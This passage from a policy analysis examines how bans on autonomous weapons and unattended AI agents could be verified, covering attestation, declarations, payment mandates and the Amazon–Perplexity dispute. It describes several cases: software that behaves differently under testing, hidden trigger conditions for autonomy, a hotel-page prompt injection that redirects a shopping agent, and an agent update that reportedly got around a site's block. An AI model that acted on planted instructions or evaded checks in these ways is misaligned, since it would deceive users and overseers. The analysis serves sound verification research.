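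If every step works, a matching hash shows the inspectors that a drone contains the deposited program, but not how that program will behave. If the people who read the source code missed an autonomous mode, every drone that had it would pass. A settings file, a map or a radio message that nobody included in the hash may also change the program's behaviour.

### Slot machines in Nevada

Nevada requires casinos to use approved software in their gambling machines, and its rules resemble Mittelsteadt's verification zones. The Nevada Gaming Commission's *Regulation 14* (2026) focuses on the "control program", the software that affects whether a bet wins or loses, including the random number generator and the functions that verify the machine's own software. A change to the control program counts as a modification of the machine, while a change to the graphics or sound normally does not. The regulation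 has separate procedures for evaluating, field-testing and approving new machines and modifications, which private laboratories registered with the state can inspect and certify.

Nevada's Gaming Control Board may inspect all gambling machines and charges manufacturers for inspections, according to its *Gaming Device Submission Instructions* (2026). The board also keeps a list of approved machines. Under Nevada Revised Statutes 463.305 (2020), anyone who operates an unapproved machine, or one with a significant unapproved modification, is subject to disciplinary action.

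In the 1990s the Board's agents also checked slot machines in casinos by connecting laptops to them. Ronald Harris, who worked for the Board, secretly wrote a cheating program for those laptops, according to the Las Vegas Sun's *Slot cheater receives seven year prison term*. When agents connected a laptop to a machine for a routine check, they unknowingly installed software that made the machine pay out a jackpot after a player bet a particular sequence of coins.

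By late 1994 Harris had found a way to cheat without altering the machines. He wrote a program that predicted the results of certain games. He and an accomplice, Reid McNeal, used it on a keno machine in Las Vegas to win $10,000 in under five minutes. That machine was presumably running its approved software, so a hash check would have found nothing wrong. The scheme ended when McNeal hit a $100,000 keno jackpot in Atlantic City and was arrested before the casino paid. Harris pleaded guilty to four counts of cheating and received a seven-year sentence. Prosecutors identified at least $42,000 in illegal jackpots but said nobody knew the full amount.

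Nevada has advantages that a treaty body would lack. A slot machine makes money only where the public can play it, so its owner gains little by hiding it. A country, however, can keep forbidden drones in a warehouse. Nevada also requires slot machine manufacturers to hold a state licence.

Harris's fraud would give armies a good reason not to let foreign inspectors connect equipment to their weapons. Soviet escorts watched the inspectors who measured neutrons from Soviet missiles, and both sides kept the readings. Software inspectors would need a similar arrangement, probably with devices that both sides had examined and that could read a drone's memory but not write to it.

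### Volkswagen's engine software

Volkswagen's emissions cheating was built into the software that regulators tested, so the company did not have to change the software after approval. In September 2015 the US Environmental Protection Agency accused Volkswagen of equipping diesel cars with software that detected official laboratory tests from clues such as the position of the steering wheel, the car's speed and the air pressure. The software ran the full pollution controls during a test and reduced them on the road, where the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides. Volkswagen said that about 11 million cars worldwide had such software.

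Volkswagen's diesel cars on sale had the same software as the cars tested in the laboratory, so a check that the two matched would have found no problem. The evidence came from road tests in 2013, when researchers at West Virginia University fitted portable measuring equipment to three diesel cars and drove them on ordinary roads. The two Volkswagens greatly exceeded the legal emissions limits. The company blamed technical faults for more than a year before it admitted the deception.

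Once researchers knew what to look for, they found code in copies of the engine software that detected emissions tests. This is a good argument for keeping code in escrow for later investigation. Someone searching a large program for anything suspicious can easily miss a small routine, but knowing that a car pollutes only on the road makes the search much narrower.

A state could hide autonomy in the same way. A drone's software might enable an autonomous mode only after a certain date, in a certain area or on receiving a coded message. Inspectors who tested the drone in a hangar would see it wait for an operator's command every time. They could try different dates and simulated locations, but they would have to guess the condition that enables the mode. The nearest equivalent of driving the car on an ordinary road would be observing the drone in a real attack, which would be too late to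 meet Nitze's standard of detecting a violation in time to respond.

Commercial agents are much easier than weapons to test in normal use. A regulator could open an ordinary account, ask an agent to buy something and see whether it paid without asking for approval. A company that wanted to cheat would have to recognise the regulator among its customers, and the regulator could make this harder by using many accounts and varying the tasks.

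### Holding an agent to an approved version

For a hosted agent, a regulator could combine escrow with remote attestation, a signed statement from a computer's security hardware about which software the computer is running. The process would be roughly as follows:

1. The provider deposits its approved software, or hashes of it.
2. When a server starts, its security hardware records a hash of each important program before the program runs.
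3. The regulator sends the server a new random number.
4. The hardware signs the number together with the recorded hashes, using a secret key that the chip's manufacturer has certified.
5. The regulator checks the signature and compares the hashes with the deposited versions.

The random number prevents the provider from reusing an old statement. Remote attestation also avoids the main weakness of a simple hash check, because the software under inspection does not calculate its own hash. But the regulator has to trust the manufacturer, and someone with physical access to a server may be able to extract the secret key, as researchers have done with some commercial processors. A provider could also obtain statements from its approved servers and send some customers' requests to others. To prevent that, the customer's software would have to refuse to connect to any server without a valid statement.

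The method would be harder to use for weapons. A state that wanted to cheat would own the drones and could take as long as it liked to attack their security chips. Rival states would also have to agree on whose chips to trust.

Depositing the model itself raises different problems. The weights of a leading AI model are among its developer's most valuable secrets, and anyone who stole them could run the model without paying to train it. A provider could keep the weights and deposit only the hash, as long as the law required it to preserve old versions. After an incident, investigators could then give the same model the same instructions and tool results and see how it behaved. Because a model's answers usually vary between runs, they would need to repeat the test, and would learn how often the model acted in a certain way but not exactly why it did so on the day. If it paid without approval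 in 12 of 200 runs, they would estimate that it does so about 6% of the time under those conditions.

A more basic problem is that an agent's autonomy can change while its code remains the same.

| Change | Hash of the model | Hash of the agent software | Effect on autonomy |
|---|---|---|---|
| The provider fixes a display fault | Same | Different | None |
| The provider installs a more capable model | Different | Same | The agent may work longer without help |
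| A user switches from manual to auto mode | Same | Same | A person no longer approves each action |
| A user adds a rule that allows all payments | Same | Same | The agent can pay without asking |
| A user tells the agent not to ask questions | Same | Same | The agent may proceed where it would have asked |

A hash check would flag the display fault but miss the last three changes. A regulator could require the provider to include permission settings in the hardware's measurements. This might work for a company whose administrator sets one policy for all employees, but it would be much less practical for users who change modes several times a day. No one could approve every instruction in advance, because users write new ones for each task.

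Frequent updates would also make review slow and labor-intensive. Suppose a provider updated its agent software five times a week and one expert needed two weeks to review each update. The regulator would need ten experts for that product alone, and security fixes would reach customers two weeks late. Drawing on Nevada's rule, the regulator could reduce the work by requiring approval only for changes to the part of the program that controls permissions.

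Mittelsteadt's checkpoint may suit commercial agents better than drones. All of an agent's tool requests already pass through the agent software. An inspector could treat the model as a quarantine zone and examine only the code that holds payments until a person approves them. If that code ran on an attested server, the user could not alter it, and the model could change every week without another inspection.

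This works for an agent with a few narrow tools, such as one for payments and one for email. It is less reliable for a coding agent that can run any command on a computer, because a command that looks like a routine test could start a script that makes a payment. The bank would be a better place for the checkpoint in such cases, since the payment has to go through it whatever software sent the request.

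### Does keeping a model in the cloud rule out autonomous weapons?

A provider can prevent a customer from altering its model by running the model for the customer and never handing over a copy. OpenAI presented this as a safeguard against autonomous weapons in *Our agreement with the Department of War* (28 February 2026), which describes terms for using its models on the Pentagon's classified systems. The company says it deploys the models only in the cloud, not on "edge devices", meaning computers in the field, such as one inside a drone. It argues that a fully autonomous weapon would need a model on such a device, so the agreement cannot permit one. It also retains control of its "safety stack", the software that screens how people use the models, and says it can "independently verify" that nobody crosses its red lines.

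Keeping a weapon's model on its developer's servers offers some protection. A weapon that depends on a distant server stops working properly when the enemy jams its connection, as Transformer explains, and the Pentagon can't secretly retrain a model it does not possess. But whether a weapon is autonomous depends on whether a person has to act after activation, not on where its computer is. The Decoder points out that a drone could take its targeting decisions from an OpenAI model over a server connection without counting as edge deployment. That drone could be jammed, but it would be autonomous while connected. A small model on board could then handle the final approach, as the guidance modules on Ukrainian drones already do.

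Anthropic reportedly considered a similar arrangement and rejected it. Hvylya's *A gradient, not a wall*, citing The Atlantic, says that the idea of keeping Anthropic's models in the cloud came up in the company's talks with the Pentagon. The models would have combined intelligence before an operation but not made decisions to kill. Anthropic concluded that the difference between cloud and edge was "less a wall and more of a gradient", because modern networks connect drones on the battlefield to data centres.

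An American drone project shows how a model can contribute to a weapon without choosing its targets. According to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Tapped for Voice Control Tech in US Drone Swarm Trial* (2026), two companies working with OpenAI were to compete to develop software for controlling drone swarms by voice. People familiar with the project said OpenAI's technology would only translate commanders' spoken orders into digital instructions, and would not operate the swarm or select targets. The weapon could still be autonomous if other software in the swarm selected the targets.

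The promise to verify is also doubtful. Transformer reports that a source told The Verge that OpenAI's classifiers, the programs that screen requests, could not confirm that a person had reviewed a target before a strike. Anthropic has the same difficulty with its commercial customers. OpenAI says that staff with security clearances will also be "in the loop", but not that they will see or approve individual attacks.

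OpenAI's red line is that nobody may use its technology to direct autonomous weapons, but the contract meant to enforce it forbids such use only "where law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control". The Pentagon policy it cites, Directive 3000.09, requires "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", which need not mean approval of each attack. OpenAI replies that the contract refers to laws and policies as they exist today, so a later change would not loosen it.

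Tillipman (2026) argues in *Military AI Policy by Contract* that such terms leave the government to interpret its own limits, while a company that disagrees may wait months or years for a remedy. OpenAI could end the contract over a violation, but only after it had happened. Tillipman considers the safety stack potentially the most meaningful protection, because it could block a forbidden use when it was attempted. But Pete Hegseth, who heads the department, had ordered in January that its AI contracts allow "any lawful use", and had told it to use models free of company policies that might limit lawful military applications. Nobody outside the negotiations knows whether the block or Hegseth's order would prevail if the safety stack stopped a use the Pentagon considered lawful.

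Outsiders have had trouble even establishing what OpenAI agreed to. *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (Biddle, 2026) reports on contract papers released after a lawsuit, one of which included a request for a model with "minimal refusal rates". OpenAI said this was an early draft and it had rejected the wording. A government lawyer confirmed that the document was the signed contract, then withdrew that confirmation within hours. In late November, Broadband Breakfast's *Pentagon Hand Caroline Zier Now Leads OpenAI's Limits on Military Artificial Intelligence* (2026) still described a ban on autonomous weapons as part of the company's Pentagon work.

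The cloud-only promise does not cover OpenAI's open-weight models. CSET's *OpenAI's Open-Weight Models Are Coming to the US Military* (2025) notes that these models have attracted military interest partly because they can run offline. Even if OpenAI's checks on its hosted models worked perfectly, only OpenAI would see the evidence. Under an international ban, China would have to trust an American company's account of how the US government was using the company's product.

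## What can declarations of intended use prove?

OpenAI's promise that nobody will use its models to direct autonomous weapons is a declaration of intent, and outsiders have little to check it against. Other proposed controls on drones and AI agents also rely on what an owner or maker declares. But people use "declaration of intent" to mean four things, and an observer would need different evidence to disprove each.

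| Declaration | Weapons example | Agent example | What would show it false |
|---|---|---|---|
| Political promise | A government pledges never to build autonomous weapons | A company pledges never to sell fully autonomous agents | One such weapon or agent, if somebody finds and recognises it |
| Statement of purpose | This drone is for use under human control | This agent is for answering customers' questions | Use, equipment or quantities that do not fit the purpose |
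| Advance notice | An exercise with 200 drones will run from 3 to 7 May | A company's agents will test a website on Tuesday | 600 drones, or traffic on Wednesday |
| Signed authority | An officer orders an attack on one vehicle | A customer lets an agent spend up to €200 | An attack on another vehicle, or a payment of €210 |

Advance notice is usually the easiest kind of declaration to check, because it gives a time, a place and often a number. Political promises can be so vague that no observation would contradict them. For example, more than fifty states have endorsed a political declaration on military AI that the United States launched in 2023. One of its commitments is that military AI should have explicit, well-defined uses. A state could meet that commitment by adding a sentence to a manual that other states never see.

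### A weapon defined by its purpose

The Chemical Weapons Convention is the best evidence that a ban can depend on purpose. Chlorine disinfects drinking water, but it killed soldiers in the First World War, so states could hardly ban it outright. Under the convention, every toxic chemical and every ingredient for making one is a chemical weapon unless its owner intends it for a permitted purpose, such as industry, farming, medicine or protection against chemical weapons. This rule, known as the general purpose criterion, also covers poisons invented after states signed the convention in 1993.

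Inspectors cannot observe an intention, but the definition also requires the types and quantities of the chemical to be consistent with the permitted purpose. Thiodiglycol, for instance, is used in some inks and dyes, but a single chemical step turns it into mustard gas. A plant that handles more than a tonne of it a year must declare the amount, and one that handles more than ten tonnes is open to routine inspection.

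Suppose a plant declares that it acquired 100 tonnes of thiodiglycol to make ink. Inspectors compare this with its purchases, production logs, stocks and sales. If the ink accounts for 93 tonnes, the tanks hold two and normal losses explain one, four tonnes are missing, enough to make about five tonnes of mustard gas. The company may have an innocent explanation, but the inspectors have a specific discrepancy to ask about. The convention itself limits each state to a total of one tonne of nerve agents and other chemicals with almost no civilian use.

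Routine inspections cover only sites that a state has declared. To check other sites, any member can request a challenge inspection anywhere on another member's territory. The accused state may cover sensitive papers and equipment but cannot refuse the visit, and only a three-quarters vote of the convention's executive council can stop it. No state seems to have requested a challenge inspection in nearly three decades.

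Inspectors have exposed false declarations. Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in 2013 and declared about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals. Inspectors later found traces of substances missing from its declaration, which Syria then amended repeatedly. Inspectors may have missed an omission in Russia's declaration. In September 2017 the body that oversees the convention confirmed that Russia had destroyed the roughly 40,000 tonnes it had declared. Six months later, somebody poisoned the former Russian spy Sergei Skripal in England with a Novichok nerve agent. Britain blamed the Russian state, which denied responsibility. If Britain was right, Russia's declaration was incomplete, even though the declared figures matched what inspectors saw.

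### Could a drone be "intended for human control"?

A treaty could borrow this approach and ban any armed drone that can choose its own targets, unless its owner intends it for human control. The experts at the weapons talks considered and rejected definitions based on purpose. Such a definition would give every owner an excuse, because there is no quantity to check against the declared use. A plant that diverts thiodiglycol ends up with too little ink, but a state has the same number of drones, batteries and warheads whether or not it secretly intends the drones to attack alone.

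The nearest equivalent to a quantity may be the number of pilots. Suppose a state declares 50,000 attack drones for human control and has 1,000 trained pilots. Each drone flies only once, so a large stock per pilot is no more suspicious than a large stock of shells per gun. But if a pilot can fly ten drones a day, the state can launch only 10,000 a day under human control. If it built launchers and trained units to launch 30,000 a day, inspectors could reasonably ask how the other 20,000 would be controlled.

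The state could reply, perhaps truthfully, that it would train more pilots in wartime or that terminal guidance lets each pilot handle more drones. The comparison could therefore reveal preparations for very large-scale autonomous attacks, but not a few hundred autonomous drones hidden in a large fleet. Inspectors could also look for drones without a control link, but the state could pass that check by fitting each drone with a cheap receiver.

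The chemical approach would work better for the December 2025 draft's exception, which would let states keep a minimum quantity of forbidden weapons for training or countermeasures. A state could declare 40 autonomous drones and their location. Inspectors could then count them and ask why the programme needed 40 rather than ten, without having to work out which drones were autonomous. But the declaration would not help inspectors find weapons that the state had not declared, as was the case with Russia's nerve agents.

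### Promises and yearly reports

Gubrud and Altmann proposed that states first declare that they would not develop, test, produce or use fully autonomous weapons. The declaration would set a norm and allow time to prevent an arms race while negotiators worked out more detailed limits. Gubrud and Altmann did not treat it as evidence of compliance. They saw a significant risk that states would secretly prepare autonomous options for weapons officially declared to be under human control.

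Other parts of the outline would make a false promise easier to expose. When the treaty took effect, states would declare which existing weapons they would destroy and which programmes they would end, giving inspectors specific commitments to check. National laws would make soldiers and citizens responsible for refusing to take part in violations and for reporting them. An engineer who had installed an autonomous mode could disprove a government's promise much more easily than an inspector who had to find that mode in the code.

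Diplomats call voluntary steps of this kind confidence-building measures. They include exchanging information, giving notice of exercises, setting up hotlines and inviting foreign observers. In *Confidence-Building Measures for Artificial Intelligence*, a report for the UN's disarmament research institute (UNIDIR), Puscas found support for such measures among states with very different views on autonomous weapons, though their reasons differed. Several supporters of a treaty insisted that these measures must not replace one, while Turkey wanted to give them priority.

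Puscas also reproduces a test that a UN expert group on outer space devised in 2013. For each measure, states should ask who will carry it out and who will be able to confirm it, what they need to demonstrate, and when and how. A notice that 10,000 soldiers will train in a certain area for a week does well on this test, because other states can confirm it with satellites or observers. A notice that a drone exercise will take place under human control does badly, because a satellite might show 200 drones in the air but not who chose their targets.

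The state holding the exercise could invite observers into the control room. A UN list of tested measures includes agreements to invite foreigners to demonstrations of new weapons. Observers who watched the operators assign each target would have good evidence about that exercise but weak evidence about the next one, when the state would know that nobody was watching.

Even declarations that give numbers and dates have failed to prevent deception. Under the Vienna Document, a European agreement on military transparency, states must invite observers to exercises with at least 13,000 troops. Russia and Belarus announced 12,700 for the Zapad exercise in 2017, while some Western estimates were several times higher. In February 2022, Belarus said that Russian troops would leave after a joint exercise ended on the 20th. On that day it announced that they were staying, and four days later Russian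 forces invaded Ukraine, some of them from Belarus. The end date showed that the declaration was false, but left Ukraine very little time to respond.

The Biological Weapons Convention relies on yearly reports instead of inspections. Since 1987, its members have been expected to report on research laboratories and unusual outbreaks of disease. In 1991 they added biological defence programmes, vaccine factories, national laws and past weapons programmes to the list of topics. In most years fewer than half of the members have sent a report, including 2021, when about 90 of 183 did. A missing report is poor evidence of a violation, because many governments lack the staff or the interest to write one.

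A report can also be false. The Soviet Union submitted reports from the first year while running a vast secret weapons programme. On their own, these reports gave Western governments little evidence of whether Moscow was complying. Governments learned much more from Vladimir Pasechnik, a senior scientist who defected to Britain in 1989, and could then compare his description of the institutes involved with the Soviet reports. Russia acknowledged a past offensive programme in its 1992 report.

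Yearly reports on autonomous weapons would probably have the same weakness, but they could still be useful over time. Puscas notes that other states come to expect compliance even with voluntary measures, and react sternly when a government suddenly abandons a practice it has followed for decades. If a state stopped reporting its drone programmes after ten years, its neighbours would want to know why.

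### Intended purpose in European law

How the EU's AI Act treats an AI system depends heavily on its intended purpose, meaning the use its provider specifies in the instructions, the sales material and statements, and the technical documentation. A system intended for ranking job applicants is normally high-risk, which brings duties on record-keeping and human oversight. Those duties might not apply to the same software if its provider intended it for sorting recipes.

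The EU's Court of Justice faced a similar question about medical devices in *Brain Products* (2012). A company argued that a rival was selling equipment for recording brain activity without the certification that medical devices need. The rival said that it did not intend its equipment for medical use. The court held that such equipment counts as a medical device only if its manufacturer intends it for a medical purpose, even if doctors could use it for diagnosis.

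The AI Act's definition of intended purpose includes advertising, so a regulator can check a provider's statements for contradictions. For example, the instructions might exclude recruitment while the website promises to find the best applicant. This check only catches careless providers, since the same company writes the instructions and the advertising. National authorities can also re-examine a provider's claim that a system in one of the Act's listed high-risk fields is not itself high-risk, and fine a provider that misclassified it to avoid the rules.

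Records of how an agent is used give a regulator more independent evidence, at least for an agent with a narrow purpose. Suppose a company declares that its hosted agent answers customers' questions about deliveries. If the model provider's statistics show that 30% of the agent's tool calls make payments, either the declaration is wrong or somebody is misusing the agent. A regulator can check tool calls against the stated purpose, much as inspectors check the amount of thiodiglycol against the amount of ink.

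This comparison doesn't work for a general-purpose agent, because its declared use is too broad. If the provider says the agent is for "everyday tasks at work", then answering emails, making payments and ranking job applicants all seem to fit. The provider could exclude recruitment in the instructions, but an employee can still paste 80 CVs into the agent and ask for the best five. Under the Act, a company that changes the intended purpose of a general-purpose system so that it becomes high-risk takes on the provider's duties. This makes the company responsible, but the regulator still has to find out about the change, which may be a single typed sentence.

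An agent's intended purpose also reveals little about its autonomy. A company could use two copies of an agent to pay invoices, one that asks for human approval and one that does not, and declare the same purpose for both. A ban on unattended agents would need providers to declare how much human approval they intend as well as what the agent is for.

### Names and certificates for agents

A declaration could be attached to the agent itself. Alan Chan and colleagues proposed in 2024 that each running copy of an AI system should have an identifier that websites and other agents could use to look up information about it. That information might include which company runs the agent and what it has permission to do.

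An identifier is useful only if others cannot copy it. Web Bot Auth, a proposed internet standard, uses digital signatures to prevent this. The company behind an agent publishes a public key, and the agent signs each request to a website with the matching private key. The website can then confirm that the request came from someone who holds that company's key. But it cannot tell whether an unsigned request came from a person or an undeclared agent.

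Feng and colleagues propose a certificate that states the highest level of autonomy an agent may operate at. An independent body would issue it after assessing the agent's model, tools and other technical details, and its operating environment. Other agents could check the certificate before giving the agent a task. Such a certificate has more value than a provider's own statement because someone else has tested the agent.

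The test still concerns what the agent could do under certain conditions, while the certificate limits what its user may let it do. Suppose the body certifies an invoice agent for level 3, at which a person comments on its plans. A user then changes a setting so that it pays every invoice overnight. The certificate is still genuine and its signature valid. To discover the violation, a regulator would have to compare the certificate with the agent's approval records. It would also have to confirm, perhaps through remote attestation, that the agent presenting the certificate was the one the body had tested.

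### A mandate to spend €200

Payment companies have a strong reason to record what a customer allowed an agent to do, because they have to settle disputes. Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), announced in September 2025 with the support of more than 60 other organisations, uses digitally signed records called mandates. A customer who is present signs the final basket, including the products and the price. A customer who will be absent can sign conditions in advance, and the agent completes the purchase when it finds something that meets them. The bank or card network receives another record showing that an agent took part and whether the customer was present.

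Suppose that on Monday a customer signs a mandate for an AI agent to buy one child car seat that fits a particular model of car, then stops paying attention. The agent may spend up to €200, including delivery, at either of two named shops before 6 p.m. on Friday.

| What the agent does | What a machine can compare | Can it detect the problem? |
|---|---|---|
| Pays €214 | The price and the limit | Yes |
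| Buys from a third shop | The shop and the list | Yes |
| Pays on Saturday | The time and the deadline | Yes |
| Changes the limit to €300 | The mandate and its signature | Yes |
| Buys one seat for €120 and another for €110 | The total of both payments and the limit | Only if it sees both payments |
| Buys a seat that does not fit the car | The product and a description in words | Sometimes |
| Pays €195 for a seat that the other named shop sells for €150 | The price and the limit | No, because the price is within the limit |

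The two seats are a problem because each shop would see a payment well below €200. The bank could add the payments if it knew both belonged to the same mandate. Someone therefore has to keep a running total, or the agent could use the same signed permission repeatedly.

The overpriced seat is harder, because the agent has complied with every condition the customer wrote down. The agent might have searched badly, or a shop might have manipulated it. Educated Guesswork's *Notes on Amazon v. Perplexity* describes a customer who asks an agent to book the cheapest hotel room. The hotel's page contains a hidden instruction, written as if by the customer, saying they have changed their mind and want a big suite. If the suite costs less than the limit in the customer's mandate, an automatic check would find nothing wrong.

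A spending limit still caps the damage, and a tight mandate is easier to enforce than a loose one. If the customer had signed for "household goods up to €5,000 this year", almost any purchase would comply. But a signature, like any other recorded approval, does not show that the customer read the conditions.

For a ban on autonomous agents, the type of mandate may matter more than the limit it sets. A signed basket is good evidence that someone using the customer's key approved that particular purchase. If the mandate instead contains conditions signed in advance, it shows that the agent could later act alone. Whether that would violate the ban depends on whether the law accepts advance approval. The weapons draft raises the same question with its limits on targets, duration and area. A commander could sign such limits before launching a drone, but unlike with a purchase, no shop or bank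 would have a matching record of what the drone attacked.

### Must a shopping agent identify itself?

Amazon and the AI company Perplexity have been disputing this question in court since November 2025, and it remains unsettled. Perplexity makes a browser called Comet, whose assistant can shop in a customer's Amazon account. A browser identifies itself to websites with a short line of text called the user-agent string. Comet used the string of Google's Chrome browser.

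In *Demand to Cease and Desist*, Amazon's lawyer Kaba (2025) told Perplexity to stop disguising Comet and to identify its agents, as Amazon's conditions of use require. According to the letter, Perplexity had agreed in November 2024 to stop an earlier service that bought goods through Amazon accounts Perplexity managed. PPC Land's *Amazon sues Perplexity over covert AI agent access to marketplace* adds that Amazon put up a technical barrier against Comet on 19 August 2025. Perplexity released an update that got around it within 24 hours, according to Amazon's complaint.

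If Amazon's account is right, it had recognised Comet despite the name Comet gave. That name was poor evidence anyway because, according to Educated Guesswork, the browser Vivaldi also mostly uses Chrome's user-agent string, and Brave often does something similar. Chrome's own string contains the names of older rivals. Browser makers do this because many websites disable features for browsers they do not recognise.

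Amazon sued under federal and California computer-hacking laws. In March 2026 it won an order barring Comet's agent from shopping on its site, as Bloomberg Law's *Amazon Wins Court Order Blocking Perplexity’s AI Shopping Bots* (2026) reports. About a week later the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, put the order on hold, according to Bloomberg Law's *Judges Let Perplexity AI Shopping Bots Stay on Amazon for Now* (2026). The appeals court threw out the order on 4 August.

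The appeals court's reasoning depended on how Comet works. Rijo describes how the assistant takes screenshots on the customer's computer and sends them to Perplexity's servers, which return instructions on where to click. Perplexity's servers do not contact Amazon's. The judges concluded that it was the customer who accessed Amazon's computers, using the assistant as a tool. McCarthy (2026), in *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*, stresses that the decision covers only what "access" means under the hacking laws. The judges noted that Amazon could still regulate access through its terms of service.

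Amazon asked for a rehearing, arguing that website owners are best placed to guard against rogue agents, according to MLex (2026). MediaPost reports that the court left its ruling in place on 10 September. The case then went back to the lower court, where Amazon filed an amended complaint on 21 September. Constantin (2026), in *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court*, reports that Amazon now relies on contract law and accuses Perplexity of misleading the appeals court, saying that server evidence contradicts something Perplexity told the judges. This is only an allegation, but if the lower court examines it, the judge will compare a company's statement with technical records.

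Amazon had also just blocked Muse, Meta's personal agent, citing security, privacy and transparency, after first asking Meta to remove Amazon from the service (Bishop, 2026, *Amazon blocks Meta’s Muse AI assistant in new standoff over agentic shopping*). One of its complaints was that Muse does not identify itself while browsing. Websites can list unwanted automated visitors in a file called robots.txt, but Muse had no user-agent name for Amazon to list (Manic, 2026, *Amazon Blocked Meta's Muse, And Robots.txt Had Nothing To Say*). Amazon relied on its conditions of use instead.

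The dispute reveals a problem with any duty to identify agents. A shop can more easily block an agent it can identify, so a company that identifies its agent honestly may lose customers to one that does not. To get accurate identification, a regulator would have to punish the use of false names, and might also have to limit the reasons a shop could give for refusing an agent that used its real name. Identification would help a regulator match a shop's orders to an agent operator's log, but it would not show whether a customer had approved a purchase.

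### When does a declaration count as evidence?

The ink plant and the spending limit suggest that a declaration has value as evidence when a verifier can reconcile it with something else. How much value depends on how likely the two would be to match if the declaration were false:

odds that it is true after a match = odds before × (chance of a match if true ÷ chance of a match if false)

Suppose a verifier initially thinks there is a 10% chance that the ink plant is cheating, so the odds that it is honest are 9 to 1. Suppose also that an honest plant's figures would balance 95% of the time and a cheating plant's 20% of the time. If the ink plant's figures balance, the odds that it is honest rise to about 43 to 1, and the chance that it is cheating falls to about 2%.

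Suppose a state declares 500 drones for human control, and independent inspectors count exactly 500. Even an accurate count doesn't show who chooses the targets. An honest state and a cheating one would be equally likely to pass, so the chance of cheating remains 10%. A signature on an agent's autonomy certificate has the same limitation, because it stays valid even if a user later turns the approvals off.

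The evidence must also be hard for the declaring party to control. If the owner of the ink plant could forge the supplier's invoices, a cheating plant's figures might balance 90% of the time, and a match would reduce the chance of cheating only from 10% to about 9.5%. A provider's sales material therefore adds little to the evidence from its instructions, but a shop's payment record can add a lot to the evidence from an agent operator's log.

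Admissions are an exception because they can be convincing without a second source. Russia had little reason to invent the past biological weapons programme it admitted to in 1992, and a shopping agent gains nothing by identifying itself to a shop that blocks agents. By the same reasoning, a verifier could usually believe a state that declared a drone to be autonomous. Arms manufacturers are less reliable because autonomy helps to sell weapons. The maker of Russia's Orion drone advertised much more autonomy than CSIS found.

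A declaration that nobody can check today may also become useful later if it turns out to be false. Under the AI Act, a company that gives the authorities incorrect information can be fined up to €7.5 million or 1% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher for a large company. If a state declared that a type of drone could not choose its own targets, and another country later captured one that could, the state could no longer claim to have been open about it.

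## Can a ban reach agents that run on private machines?

A regulator can check a hosted agent because the agent has to contact its provider before every step. A user can avoid the provider by downloading an open-weight model, whose trained parameters are publicly available, and running it with free agent software. No outside company then sees the model's calls. If the user lies about how the agent works, there may be no evidence of the lie until the agent acts on someone else's system.

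### OpenClaw with and without a provider

OpenClaw is a free, open-source agent that the Austrian programmer Peter Steinberger first published in November 2025. It runs on the user's own computer, takes instructions through messaging apps such as Signal and Telegram, and can work with the user's email, calendar and files. By March 2026, 247,000 users of the code-sharing site GitHub had starred it, which publicly bookmarks a project.

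An agent that runs on a private computer may still use a model that runs elsewhere. Suppose a freelance designer wants OpenClaw to answer clients' emails and pay invoices overnight. OpenClaw's documentation, *Local models*, covers four arrangements, which differ in who could monitor the agent.

| Where the model runs | Who sees the model's calls |
|---|---|
| On a model company's servers, such as Anthropic's | The model company |
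| On a hosting service that offers open-weight models | The hosting service |
| Partly on a company's servers, partly on the designer's computer | The company, but only for its share of the steps |
| Entirely on the designer's computer | Only the designer |

In one of the mixed arrangements, Claude does the work and a local model takes over when Claude is unavailable. If Anthropic suspended the designer's account for running an unattended agent, the local model could presumably continue the work.

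A fully local agent is quick to set up. The chipmaker NVIDIA publishes a guide to running OpenClaw on its hardware and estimates 30 minutes for installation, plus the time to download a model. No data leaves the machine unless the user connects outside services. The designer's agent would need some of these, because it cannot answer emails or pay invoices without contacting a mail server and a bank. Other companies could therefore still see the agent's actions, but not its model calls. The designer would also lose the provider's safety filters, according to OpenClaw's documentation.

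The documentation recommends at least two top-specification Mac Studio computers, or an equivalent set of graphics cards, to run an agent comfortably. Such a setup costs about $30,000. A single graphics card with 24 gigabytes of memory can handle only lighter tasks, and more slowly.

Governments have mostly responded to OpenClaw with warnings and workplace rules. On 12 February 2026, the Dutch data protection authority formally warned of data breaches and account takeovers, according to PPC Land's *Dutch authority flags open source AI agents as a Trojan horse*. A month later, China's central government warned state enterprises and agencies not to install OpenClaw on office computers, as Tom's Hardware's *China bans OpenClaw from government computers and issues security guidelines* reports. Some Chinese users had complained that agents deleted documents or did not follow instructions. The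 Council on Foreign Relations' *China's Platform Economy Is an AI Deployment Engine* adds that several schools banned the software and that China's cyber emergency team wrote a usage guide for the public, developers and cloud companies.

An employer can enforce a workplace rule fairly easily because it controls the office computers and can list the programs on them. A government has no comparable access to people's home computers.

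### How good are the models anyone can download?

Open-weight models are only months behind the best closed ones, so a ban could not ignore them for long. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures the gap by finding the first day a publicly available closed model reached an open-weight model's benchmark score. On 3 December 2026, the best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot, was 93 days behind, and the best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. The research group Epoch AI, using its own index, found an average gap of four months since January 2026.

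These figures compare models on sale, and Raschka notes that companies may have reached the same scores earlier with private models. Benchmarks may also miss differences that matter over a long unattended run, such as how often a model recovers from its own mistakes.

The designer could not easily run the strongest open-weight models at home. Kimi K3, the predecessor of K3.1 Pro, has 2.8 trillion parameters (Shen, 2026, *Why China's open-weight AI model Kimi K3 is sparking anxiety*). Even if each parameter took only half a byte, the model would fill 1.4 terabytes of memory, which is as much as eleven NVIDIA DGX Spark desktop machines have in their larger version. A company could afford that many machines, but few private users would buy them to pay invoices.

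Models small enough to run on one consumer graphics card are further behind the frontier. In 2025 the best of them trailed it by a year or less, according to Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and Gradient Updates of 2025*. If that is still true, a home user today can run a model about as good as the best hosted ones of late 2025, when the longest Claude Code runs lasted tens of minutes.

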